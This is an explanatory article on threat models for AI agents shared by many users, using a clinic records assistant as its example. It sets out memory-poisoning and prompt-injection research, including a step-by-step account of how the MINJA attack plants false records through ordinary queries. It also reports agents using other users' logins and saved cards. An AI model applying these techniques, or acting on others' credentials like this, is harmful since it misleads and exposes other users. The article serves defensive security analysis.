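# When one user of an AI agent can affect another: threat models for multi-user deployments

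## Agents, memory and what a threat model assumes

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, and often to a memory, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The tools may search a database, run code, send an email or book an appointment. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model outputs a tool request, software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there.

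Organisations increasingly give one agent to many people. A team adds it to a chat channel, for example, or a hospital department connects it to its records. The agent saves work by keeping some of what it learned from one person's requests to use in the next person's. But this also means that what one person types may change what the agent does for somebody else, either by accident or because the first person intended it. Research on this problem is recent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that had come to involve people besides their main user, and 53 of them dated from 2025 or 2026.

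### How an agent handles a request

The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, which is the text it takes in at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. Space is limited, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. The software around the model therefore has to choose what goes in, and anyone who can influence that choice has some influence over the reply.

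An agent loses the contents of its context window when a conversation ends. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial for programmers, gives the example of a research agent that reads eight long reviews, about 329,000 tokens in all. The agent starts the next day with none of its findings unless it has written notes to storage outside the window. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents still don't carry over to later sessions automatically.

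Long-term memory fills that gap. The agent or its software saves records and later brings some of them back into the context window, a step called retrieval. A memory bank is a store of past requests and results from which the agent retrieves examples or facts.

EHRAgent, a research system for hospital records, shows the whole cycle. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EHRAgent*, built it so that clinicians could question a patient database in ordinary language instead of waiting for a data engineer. One of the databases they used, MIMIC-III, has 26 tables covering 46,000 patients. A question passes through these steps:

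1. The model reads descriptions of the tables and writes a short background note on where the answer probably lies. For a question about aspirin, that would be the drug-name column of the prescriptions table.
2. The software compares the new question with the past questions in the memory bank and retrieves the few that most resemble it, together with the code that answered them. It measures resemblance by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other.
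3. The table descriptions, tool definitions, retrieved examples, question and background note all go into the context window, and the model writes code to find the answer.
4. A separate program runs the code on the database and returns a result or an error message. The model revises the code after an error, and the loop continues until the model has an answer or runs out of permitted steps.
5. If the code worked, the system keeps it in the memory bank as an example for later questions.

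Step 2 compares only spelling. It does not check who asked the earlier question or whether the earlier answer was correct.

Step 5 depends on a person or program judging that the code worked. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe a common arrangement in which the user who asked the question also gives feedback on the answer, and that feedback determines whether the system keeps the record.

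### Sessions, accounts and tenants

A session is one continuous conversation or task. A user account is the identity a person signs in with, and one account may have hundreds of sessions. A tenant is a customer organisation with its own accounts, and a provider may serve many tenants from the same machines. If a clinic rents an agent from a software company, the clinic is the tenant, each nurse has an account, and a nurse's conversation on Monday morning is a session.

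Providers of hosted software usually put the strongest isolation between tenants, since two customers may be competitors. Designers tend to place more trust in users within the same tenant, since they are colleagues.

Language models fit this scheme badly. Chen and colleagues use "single-user assumption" for the habit of organising an assistant's information and authority around one main user. Even standard chat templates follow this habit, with a single "user" role for everything a human types. If three people write in one conversation, their messages arrive under the same label unless the application adds their names.

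### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what a system should protect, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Threat modelling is much older than AI agents. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treat it as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence for chosen data. They offer it to organisations that would otherwise rely only on general "best practice" advice.

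*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) defines each part of a threat model for a health-records agent. The assets to protect are the correctness of the agent's output and the integrity of its memory. The attacker is a regular user with no special privileges, and the victim is another legitimate user. The attacker aims to get harmful records into long-term memory, where the agent will reuse them. The attacker can send as many messages as the rate limits allow but cannot read or write the memory directly.

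A threat model also needs a trust boundary, which separates the parties that the designers assume trust one another from everyone else. An introduction to threat modeling from Tufts University advises drawing these boundaries on a diagram of the system, along with the flows of data between people and components. The diagram is useful for an agent because its memory bank often sits inside the boundary but stores messages from outside it.

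NIST's classification of attacks on AI (2025) lists four attacker goals: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, extracting private information, and getting round restrictions on its use. It also lists four capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, or resources the model will read, such as web pages and documents, or may have only query access, which is the ability to send the system messages. From here on, an ordinary user is someone who has only query access and can read the agent's replies. Backend access is the ability to read or change the agent's stored data, prompts or code directly, as an operator or an intruder can.

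Whether a finding matters in practice depends heavily on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Lin and colleagues report that AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, succeeded at least 80% of the time with fewer than one in a thousand records poisoned. However, the attacker has to place those records directly in the memory bank, and the victim's request has to contain a special trigger phrase. Someone with that much access to a clinic's systems could probably do plenty of damage without involving the agent, so an operator could reasonably treat the attack as a general database security problem.

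Dong and colleagues set out to get harmful records into the memory bank without that access. Their attacker is an ordinary user who cannot edit the memory or interfere with anyone else's messages. If the attack works under those conditions, anyone with a login is a possible attacker, not just a handful of administrators and successful intruders.

Dong and colleagues explicitly assume that all users share one memory bank. If each user had a separate bank, the attacker would first have to get into the victim's account. They argue that hijacking an account is still far easier than gaining the system-level privileges that earlier attacks required. That seems right, but hijacking an account is a different attack from sending messages under one's own name.

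The boundary can also differ between studies of similar agents. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on agents with memory, uses the example of an email assistant that works with the user's credentials. It treats the user as trusted and outside content as untrusted, and the attacker is a stranger who wants to send the user's data elsewhere. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, the attacker may also be another person who shares the memory. That person cannot write to the store directly, alter anyone else's messages or forge the record of which channel a message came through. Their messages should have authority only over their own affairs. An agent could do well against the stranger and still have no protection against someone who shares its memory, because the first threat model does not include that attacker.

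### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. It works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. NIST compares the weakness to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database runs commands that an attacker typed into a field meant for data.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the primary user of the system and types the injected text into the conversation. For example, the operator might instruct the agent to discuss only appointments, and the user writes something that leads the model to ignore that instruction. The attacker may want forbidden output, the operator's hidden prompt, or private information in the context window that the user was not supposed to see. The risk is greater with an agent because the user may also steer its tools and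 use them to reach the systems connected to it.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the agent and doesn't need an account. The attacker plants text in a resource they control and the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. When a user asks an innocent question and the agent fetches that resource, the planted text enters the context window along with the facts the user wanted, and the user is often the one harmed.

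A colleague who misuses a shared agent fits neither description well. The colleague has an account and types messages like a direct attacker but, like an indirect attacker, harms someone else, who did nothing unusual. Both NIST definitions refer to "the primary user", and an agent that serves a team may not have one.

### One records assistant, four deployments

Suppose a doctor, a nurse and a receptionist at a small clinic use a records assistant built much like EHRAgent. It can query the patient database, book appointments and send messages to patients. The clinic could set up the same model and tools in at least four ways.

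| Deployment | Conversation | Memory | Credentials the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's machine | The doctor's | A file on the doctor's laptop | The doctor's |
| Hosted, private memories | Separate for each account | One bank per account | Those of the person asking |
| Hosted, pooled memory | Separate for each account | One bank for all staff | Those of the person asking |
| Group channel | One for everybody | The channel's history | One service account |

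On the doctor's own laptop, the assistant has one user, and the threat model of *Trojan Hippo Bench* fits it fairly well. The nurse and the receptionist cannot send it messages, but they can still affect it through what it reads. When the doctor asks about a patient, the nurse's latest entry in that patient's chart may enter its context window, and an entry containing instructions would be an indirect prompt injection. All four deployments have this route because they use the same patient database. They differ in which parts of the agent itself their users share.

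In the second deployment, a software company hosts the assistant, and each staff member signs in to a separate memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a customer-support agent of this design as its worked example, and rates the risk of leaking private data highest where several users share a namespace (a common area of storage). Private memories avoid that arrangement, but users may still share other components. Chen and colleagues describe an application that was designed for one person on a local machine but ended up on a shared cloud server. Two people ran it in separate sessions, and both sessions used one cache (a temporary store of recent results) that did not distinguish between them.

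The third deployment keeps the separate accounts and conversations but saves everyone's successful requests in one memory bank. If the nurse has already found the right query for last month's blood results, the doctor's assistant can reuse it. Sunil and colleagues assume this design for their records agent, with one memory for all healthcare staff, because each person's questions are useful to the others. Dong and colleagues add that agents need a large stock of varied records to perform well, and a single user may never supply enough.

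In the fourth, the clinic adds the assistant to a group channel where all three people write in one shared conversation. The assistant reaches the database through a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. This account is the assistant's delegated authority, meaning the permissions and credentials it uses when it acts for people. The account needs enough access to handle the doctor's requests, so it may open records that the receptionist's own login could not.

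Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give a compact way to describe such systems, which they apply both to a shared memory bank and to a shared conversation in a Slack workspace. Call the stored material S, the person asking u, the request x, the reply y and any actions a. Each request then involves a read, an answer and a write:

- z = R(S, u, x): the system reads from the store and puts some material, z, in front of the model.
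- (y, a) = f(u, x, z): the agent replies and acts on the basis of the request and that material.
- S_new = W(S, u, x, y, a): the system updates the store.

The person's identity, u, appears in all three lines, but a real system doesn't have to use it. With private memories, R returns only what belongs to u. With the clinic's pooled memory, R retrieves similar questions regardless of who asked them. In the group channel, S is the conversation itself, and R gives the model much the same history whoever is asking.

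When choosing among the four, the clinic's manager would want to know which of them let one staff member change what another receives, and whether an ordinary message is enough to do it.

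## When does an ordinary message do the work of backend access?

Early attacks on agent memory, including the one in *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), needed backend access. *AgentPoison* targets agents that retrieve stored records by embedding. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and then picks the stored records whose lists are closest to that of the new request.

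The attacker searches for a trigger, a short string of words that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of that number space. The planted records contain the same trigger, so they are the nearest records to any request that includes it. For requests without the trigger, the agent retrieves ordinary records and behaves normally. The attacker also favours triggers that read naturally and get the model to produce the harmful action.

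Chen and colleagues tested this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent. The agents retrieved planted records 82% of the time and did what the attacker wanted 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary requests dropped by less than 1%. The success rate of at least 80% mentioned earlier is therefore closer to the 82% retrieval rate than to the 63% rate for the whole attack.

This attacker has write access and can inspect the embedding model, although the triggers also worked on others the attacker had not inspected. When Gowda (2026) re-ran the attack in *MEMSAD*, the agent retrieved the planted records for 25% of requests without the trigger and 100% of requests with it. Gowda notes that getting the trigger into someone else's request requires control of the agent's front end or a further prompt injection. A person who can only type their own messages lacks write access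 and has no obvious way to plant the trigger.

### Who does the writing

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, divide memory injection into two kinds. In direct memory injection, the attacker changes the backend storage, such as a database or log file, after a permissions mistake, a break-in or help from an insider. In indirect memory injection, the attacker sends text in an earlier conversation that gets the agent to store a false record itself. Patlan and colleagues point out that the indirect kind has a much lower barrier to entry, and they demonstrated it on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts published attacks along similar lines, by whether the adversary or the agent writes to memory, and also covers attacks that arrive through files, web content and other agents.

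In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), the server uses a secret key to sign every record that arrives through the normal write path, and the agent ignores records without a valid signature. This defence cut the success rate of attacks that inserted unsigned records from 93–100% to zero. But it doesn't stop a legitimate user from getting the agent to save something harmful with an ordinary message, because the server writes that record itself and gives it a valid signature.

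Backend access still lets an attacker do more than a user account does. An intruder with backend access may be able to read everyone's records, delete the correct ones or rewrite the agent's standing instructions. The attacker in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) can do none of this, and cannot raise a record's trust level or change how the system ranks it. An ordinary message can replace backend access only for adding a record that misleads the agent later, which is all that AgentPoison's attacker used write access for.

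### Comparing the same request with and without the other user

The read, answer and write steps from Yang and colleagues' model also provide a test of whether one user has affected another. Let S be the clinic's store before the nurse makes a request, and let S⁺ be the store afterwards:

S⁺ = W(S, nurse, x, y, a)

Now run the doctor's request, q, once with each version of the store:

- Without the nurse's activity: (y₀, a₀) = f(doctor, q, R(S, doctor, q))
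- With it: (y₁, a₁) = f(doctor, q, R(S⁺, doctor, q))

A cross-user effect is a change in the agent's output or action for one user that would not have occurred without another user's activity. Here, it is a difference between the two results caused by what the nurse added. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one user asks for a count of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. A later user asks for the same count, meaning the calendar year, but gets the figure for the past 12 months. Without the earlier request, the agent answers correctly.

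One pair of runs proves little, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. Yang and colleagues ran each pairing three times and used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier user's record. Detecting rarer effects takes many more runs. If the agent picks the wrong patient in 1 run out of 50 without the nurse's record and in 20 out of 50 with it, the record is very probably responsible.

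An effect may also be welcome. The clinic pools its memory so that the nurse's work can improve the doctor's answers. Yang and colleagues count a change as contamination only if it harms the later user's task. Computer security has a much stricter property called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982 for systems holding classified data. It requires that nothing users with high clearance do can change the outputs that users with low clearance see. A clinic with pooled memory has deliberately given up that guarantee between its staff, so it has to decide which effects it will accept.

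### Five conditions

An ordinary message is enough to harm another user if all of the following hold:

1. Something from the message, or from the agent's reply to it, reaches stored state.
2. It is still there when another user makes a request.
3. That request brings it back into the model's context window.
4. The agent follows it.
5. The resulting answer or action has consequences.

None of these requires the attacker to touch the database. The real disagreement is over how often they hold.

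Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured something close to all five in *MemSecBench*. They placed malicious content in 310 simulated tasks and ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the agent wrote to memory in 91.1% of cases, and the harmful meaning persisted in 84.2%. A later task recalled it in 76.1% of cases, the agent adopted it in 53.7%, and the whole chain ended in the specified consequence in 50.3%. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives pass rates of about 92%, 90%, 71% and 94% for the last four steps.

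These rates measure how agents handle a poisoned record once it has a fair chance to be used. The designers wrote later tasks in which the record could naturally come up again, and the attacker and victim did not need separate accounts. The rates don't measure how often one colleague could poison another's results.

#### Reaching the store

A user cannot dictate what the system saves, because the agent writes its own reply and the software may summarise the exchange or keep it only if the task succeeded. Gowda treats this as a real restriction. An attacker who can only send messages can add only records that the system would save from legitimate requests, whereas someone with write access can add any text.

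But that smaller set seems large enough. Dong and colleagues got the records they wanted into memory in 98.2% of attempts on average. Checking records for false statements wouldn't necessarily help. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, found that authentic records of successful tasks could mislead agents when the memory no longer reflected the circumstances in which those records applied. In some systems, combining the same records in a different order changed what the agent did later.

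The condition fails if the agent saves nothing from users' conversations. For instance, an operator could write all the examples by hand, but would then lose most of the benefit of a memory that learns from use.

#### Staying there

Memory systems summarise, merge and delete old records, so a harmful record might disappear. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through 155 sequences of tasks, some 60 sessions long, in five memory systems. All five were susceptible, to widely varying degrees. The text entered through a single tool result instead of a user's message, but the question of whether it lasts is the same.

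Harmful text can persist, meaning that the original record survives and comes back, or propagate, meaning that the agent retrieves the text during a later task and saves it again in a new or rewritten record. An administrator who deletes the original has not removed these later copies.

Summarising can also make a record more dangerous. The MemSecBench paper gives the example of a supplier's document with a payment procedure valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details but not the date, so a temporary arrangement becomes a permanent rule. In a group channel, a record doesn't need to last long to affect another user, since the next person may ask something a minute later.

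#### Coming back for someone else

The argument is weakest here for many products. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes OpenAI, AWS Bedrock and the memory service Mem0 as enforcing strict isolation between users. If that isolation works, the agent never retrieves a record from the nurse's memory for the doctor, however harmful the record is.

Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT as an example of sharing because it has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". This is a poor example, because letting a company use one's data to improve a model is different from putting one's memories in a bank that the agent searches when answering other people's requests. The condition that users share memory is much easier to defend for agents that pool it by design, such as a records assistant for one hospital department.

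Searches of a pooled store often return other users' records. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a pooled store from 763 past logins by the 99 simulated users of AppWorld, a test environment with working copies of everyday apps. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five retrieved notes included another user's login. This figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing, searching and retrieving the notes, and only splitting the store by user brought it to zero.

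A memory store with many legitimate records might also protect its users, if those records crowd out a malicious one. Sunil and colleagues found a large effect when they repeated Dong and colleagues' attack on a records agent. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. When it started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

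This result is a serious objection to quoting success rates from tests on empty memories, but it is weaker evidence that a real store would be safe. The experiment used only one pair of patients, and the attacker sent only two messages before the test, although sending four made no significant difference. An attacker could also look for a patient or topic for which the store has no good records yet.

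#### Being followed

In MemSecBench, more attacks failed at this step than at any other. Under ordinary retrieval, So and colleagues found an even bigger drop. Other people's logins kept appearing in the context window, but one model used them in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions and in 3 of 60 when the notes stated the logins as facts about the current user.

They then made the test harder by removing the user's own login for one app and replacing it with a single working login that belonged to someone else but was worded as the user's own record. Seven models used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs. Putting the user's own login back next to it cut this from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for one model and 0 for another. Naming the owner of each login also reduced misuse, from 92 of 305 runs to 1 in paired tests that changed only the names.

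Whether the agent follows a record depends heavily on the record's wording and on whether a better record is stored alongside it. Nobody in this experiment was trying to cause harm. An attacker with some influence over the wording would presumably aim for the harder case, and So and colleagues found that labelling a login with the wrong owner restored much of the misuse.

Models also seem more likely to follow instructions in their own memories than in other text. Patlan and colleagues placed the same core instructions either in external data or in retrieved memory. Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed the instructions in external data, but the attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time on the most advanced reasoning model the researchers tested. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better.

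#### Having consequences

An agent can follow a bad record without hurting anyone. The doctor may notice that the answer is about the wrong patient, or the database may refuse the change. In So and colleagues' hard case, each model used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, but the other person's account changed in only 4 to 15.

That gap results partly from what they measured. In the email app, most misuse was reading the other person's mail, which leaves the account unchanged but violates their privacy. They also found 29 runs in which the agent passed the official success test while using another user's login. In one of these, it bought the requested earbuds with someone else's saved card. Anyone testing this condition therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a consequence, and check the other person's account as well as the agent's answer.

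### A worked example with invented numbers

So et al. calculate the chance of harm by multiplying three probabilities: that another user's login reaches the context window, that the agent then uses it, and that the account changes as a result. The same method works for the five conditions. Suppose the clinic's assistant has a pooled memory and a group channel, and can add notes to patients' charts. Suppose also that the receptionist wants the doctor to receive a wrong answer.

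All the probabilities below are invented. Each one assumes that the conditions to its left already hold, and the last column is the product.

| Route | Stored | Still there | Brought back | Followed | Consequence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled memory | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Group channel | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chart note | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

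If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them harms the doctor's next relevant request is 1 − (0.91 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 15%. If the clinic gives each person a private memory, "Brought back" becomes zero in the first row, which closes that route. The other two are unaffected, so the chance of harm is still 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 7%.

Alternatively, the clinic could keep the pooled memory and label each record with its owner. If this lowers "followed" in the first row from 0.5 to 0.05, the total is about 8%, which looks almost as good as separating the memories.

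The pooled memory looks worse over time, because while the record remains there, the doctor may make many requests that could retrieve it. Without labels, each such request has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% chance of ending in harm. Over ten of them, the chance of harm is 0.72 × (1 − 0.875¹⁰), or about 53%. With labels it is about 9%, and with private memories it stays at zero.

The ten-request figures are likely to be too high because they treat requests as independent, whereas a model that ignores a record once will probably ignore it again. Correcting for this would still leave a difference between weakening a link and removing it.

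### Hard cases

#### A stolen account

Someone who steals the nurse's password can send the assistant messages in the nurse's name. If memories are private, the false records go into the nurse's own bank and mislead the agent when the real nurse next uses it. The u in the model stands for whatever identity the system has on record, so the attacker and the nurse count as one user. Under that definition there is no cross-user effect, even though one person has affected another.

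It makes sense for a threat model to treat the theft as a separate step because it needs a different defence. Better sign-in security would help, but separating accounts would not. If the memory is pooled, stealing an account gives the thief little extra ability to poison that memory, because any account would do. The thief's main advantage is that the records carry the nurse's name, so labels showing who wrote what identify the wrong person.

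#### A document shared between colleagues

The nurse edits a treatment protocol in a shared folder, and the doctor's assistant reads it. The edit changes the answer the doctor gets, so the comparison test finds an effect. Usually everybody wants that effect. If the nurse instead hid instructions for the assistant in the document, that would be an indirect prompt injection.

In both versions, the nurse used permission to edit a file and didn't need to message the agent. The case would belong with the five conditions only if the nurse had asked the agent to make the edit, because then a message to the agent would have changed the stored document. An operator should therefore check which shared files the agent can write to, as well as which it can read.

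The two kinds of sharing can also combine. Suppose the doctor's assistant reads the document and saves a summary in the pooled memory. The receptionist, who never opened the document, may then get an answer based on it. The summary came from the doctor's session, though the doctor did nothing wrong.

#### An attacker with many accounts

Suppose one person controls ten accounts and uses each to store the same false record, while the agent retrieves three records at a time. If a tester removes one account's activity at a time, none of the ten appears to affect the victim, because the other nine still supply enough copies. The tester has to remove the activity of all ten together to see the effect, and must therefore first suspect that the accounts are connected.

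Extra accounts also weaken defences that rely on bad records being rare. Besides signing, Sharma proposes that the agent take the 20 closest records, answer from five drawn at random, do this five times in total, and go with the majority. If one of the 20 records is malicious, the chance of a malicious majority is at most 10.4%. With two malicious records, the worst-case bound rises to about 40%, and with three, to 68%. Sharma tested the 20-record version with only one malicious record. Still, capping the number of records each account can store is not much use against someone who can open more accounts.

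### What published studies assume about access

Gowda sorts attacks into three grades of access. WRITE lets the attacker put any text in the store, as in AgentPoison. QUERY limits the attacker to records that the system saves from ordinary requests, as in Dong and colleagues' attack. SINGLE allows the attacker one record, with its content fixed in advance. Gowda's example is the attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which takes one interaction.

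Gowda says the single-interaction attack requires the weakest assumptions about the attacker. That is true of access to the store, but Tian and colleagues also let their attacker inspect the internal workings of the agent's language model. The attacker uses them to search for a short string that pushes the model towards a chosen answer wherever the string appears in the context window. A receptionist using a hosted assistant normally can't do this. It becomes realistic if the assistant runs on an openly available model or a modified version of one, and Tian and colleagues found that their strings often worked on related models too.

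At best, the agent retrieved their planted record for 35.4% of requests on the chosen topic, and the record produced the chosen answer 76.6% of the time when retrieved. Even if both figures came from the same test, the attack would succeed on only about 27% of requests on that topic.

Some studies define write access so broadly that it covers very different attackers. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) examines an attacker who makes an agent treat a safety check as already done. The attacker can write entries into memory, and may be an insider, a compromised plugin or another user of a shared store. But the attacker must know the record format, including the source labels, and a colleague who can only send messages may be unable to set those labels. By contrast, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) excludes both the user's own message channel and memories shared by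 several users, so its attacker is always an outsider.

The last column below judges whether someone with nothing but an ordinary account could meet each study's assumptions.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Other assumptions | Is an ordinary account enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AgentPoison | Add records to the database | Can inspect the embedding model; victim's request contains the trigger | No |
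| Patlan and colleagues, direct injection | Change stored history | Permissions mistake, break-in or insider | No |
| Patlan and colleagues, indirect injection | Send messages that the agent saves | Users and apps share one history | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Send requests and read replies | All users share one memory bank | Yes |
| Tian and colleagues | Send one message | Can inspect the language model | Only with access to the model or a close relative |
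| Sharma, unsigned attacker | Add records to the database | Knows the embedding model and retrieval method | No |
| Sharma, legitimate user | Get a limited number of records saved | Same knowledge | Yes, with that knowledge |
| *Utility Under Attack* | Write through an untrusted channel | Knows which questions are likely | Yes, if that channel accepts users' text |
| *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* | Write entries into memory | Knows the record format | Only if users can produce such entries |
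| Yang and colleagues, MemoryDojo | Add text to one tool result | Agent saves its sessions | No account needed, but the attacker must control something the agent reads |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | Plant content that the agent reads | No shared memory and no use of the message channel | Does not apply |
| Chen and colleagues, MemSecBench | Control a file or message that reaches the agent | Leaves out how the attacker gets an account or session | Yes for messages, if the victim shares the memory |
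| Pan and colleagues, content poisoning | Choose what the memory says | Access to storage | No |
| Pan and colleagues, four other methods | Change the experiences behind a memory, which ones the system keeps, or their order | Something outside the system can influence these | Depends on the system |

Success rates from different rows are not directly comparable, even when the access looks similar. Pan and colleagues, for example, count only requests that the agent handled correctly both without memory and with clean memory. Their rate is the share of those requests for which poisoning caused the unwanted behaviour, and they say that it does not measure how common such attacks are in deployed systems.

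## Shared long-term memory

Dong and colleagues' attack, MINJA (Memory INJection Attack), needs only an ordinary account and a pooled memory, both of which the clinic's third deployment gives every member of staff. Later researchers have questioned how well it would work outside a laboratory, and others have built attacks that avoid some of its limits.

### How MINJA plants a record

Suppose the receptionist wants anyone who asks about patient A to receive patient B's data. The ideal record would pair an ordinary question about A with the steps for answering the same question about B. When the doctor later asks something similar about A, the agent would retrieve the record as an example and copy its steps.

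The receptionist cannot write that record directly, because the agent writes the answer half. A model that receives an ordinary question about A also has no reason to look up B. Dong and colleagues get round this with three devices:

1. **A misleading link.** The answer in the false record opens with a general claim connecting the two patients, such as that A's data now sits in B's file. This gives the model an apparent reason to switch, and it fits any question about A.
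2. **A prompt that makes the agent state the link.** The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a few sentences asserting the claim. The agent repeats the claim at the start of its own answer and then looks up B. The system saves the question and answer together.
3. **Gradual shortening.** The attacker asks the question again with part of the added text removed, and then again with more removed. Each time, the agent retrieves its own earlier answers as examples and follows them, so it goes on stating the link even as the message drops it. The last message is just the ordinary question.

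The stored records therefore change as follows:

- First record: question about A + added text → link + steps for B
- Last record: question about A → link + steps for B

The agent searches its memory by comparing questions, so only the question in each record affects retrieval. Removing the added text from the stored question makes the record look normal and brings it closer to what the doctor will type. The false claim then remains only in the agent's answer, where an administrator might mistake it for the agent's own conclusion.

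Shortening contributes less than its place in the method suggests. When Dong and colleagues left it out for three pairs of drugs, injection success fell from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success fell only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

### What Dong and colleagues tested

Dong and colleagues attacked three agents on four datasets. EHRAgent answered questions about two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP, a shopping agent, searched WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The third agent, which they built themselves, answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In the MMLU attack, the attacker chose a word and tried to make the agent move its answer four letters down the alphabet whenever that word appeared.

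Two of the agents ran on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making six configurations, each with nine victim-target pairs. For each pair, the attacker had 15 questions to plant, shuffled among 50 requests from ordinary users. Dong and colleagues then asked 30 new questions about the victim. For the question-answering agent, they used 10 questions to plant, 30 ordinary requests and 10 test questions.

| Agent and model | Dataset | What the attacker swaps | Injection success | Attack success | Attack success, lowest and highest pair |
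|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43–77% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | Drugs | 98.5% | 90.0% | 87–97% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | WebShop | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% | 57–97% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | WebShop | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93–100% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% | 40–100% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% | 30–100% |

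Success rates averaged 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. The attack's success rate varied widely and was lowest for swapping patients, the case most like the clinic's.

Injecting a malicious record into shared memory is easier than getting the agent to retrieve it for a victim, because the attacker writes the injection message and the agent retrieves the attacker's own earlier records to answer it. The attacker has not seen the victim's question, which may resemble another user's record more closely than the attacker's.

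Both rates are based on what the agent wrote. An injection counts as successful if the agent produces the attacker's steps in reply to an attack question. Dong and colleagues set EHRAgent and the question-answering agent to save every request. EHRAgent normally saves a record only if its code worked, but this check would probably not have stopped many false records, because code that looks up the wrong patient still runs.

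The attack counts as successful if the agent's response to a test question contains the attacker's steps, which corresponds to the fourth of the five conditions, being followed. Nobody measured whether a clinician would have noticed that the answer was about someone else.

### Do correct records crowd out the false ones?

Dong and colleagues checked whether a busier memory would protect its users. They took three pairs from each of three datasets, kept the attacker's 15 questions, and varied the number of ordinary requests. Attack success changed as follows:

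| Ordinary requests | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, patients | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| eICU, drugs | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| WebShop, products | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

The attack became less than half as effective on MIMIC-III but barely weakened on the other two. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar across patients, so a question about another patient can resemble the doctor's question more closely than the attacker's record does.

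A hundred requests is still a small memory for a hospital department. On MIMIC-III, each attack question is stored up to five times, in progressively shorter versions, so 15 questions can leave 75 records. Even in the busiest condition, the attacker may have written about 42% of the stored records.

None of the ordinary requests mentioned the victim, either, so the agent never had a correct record about patient A to use instead of the false one. When Sunil and colleagues supplied correct records in the test described earlier, attack success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 6.67%. They conclude that a real health system, with perhaps millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way.

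The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Dong and colleagues | Sunil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim-target pairs | Nine per configuration, three when varying ordinary requests | One, with 50 versions of the attack text |
| Attack messages before the test | 10 or 15 questions, each shortened in steps | Two, or four in a variation |
| Correct records about the victim | None | Two of the six starting records |
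| How the agent finds records | Similarity of meaning, by embedding | Edit distance |
| Records retrieved | Three to five | Three, or five and ten in variations |

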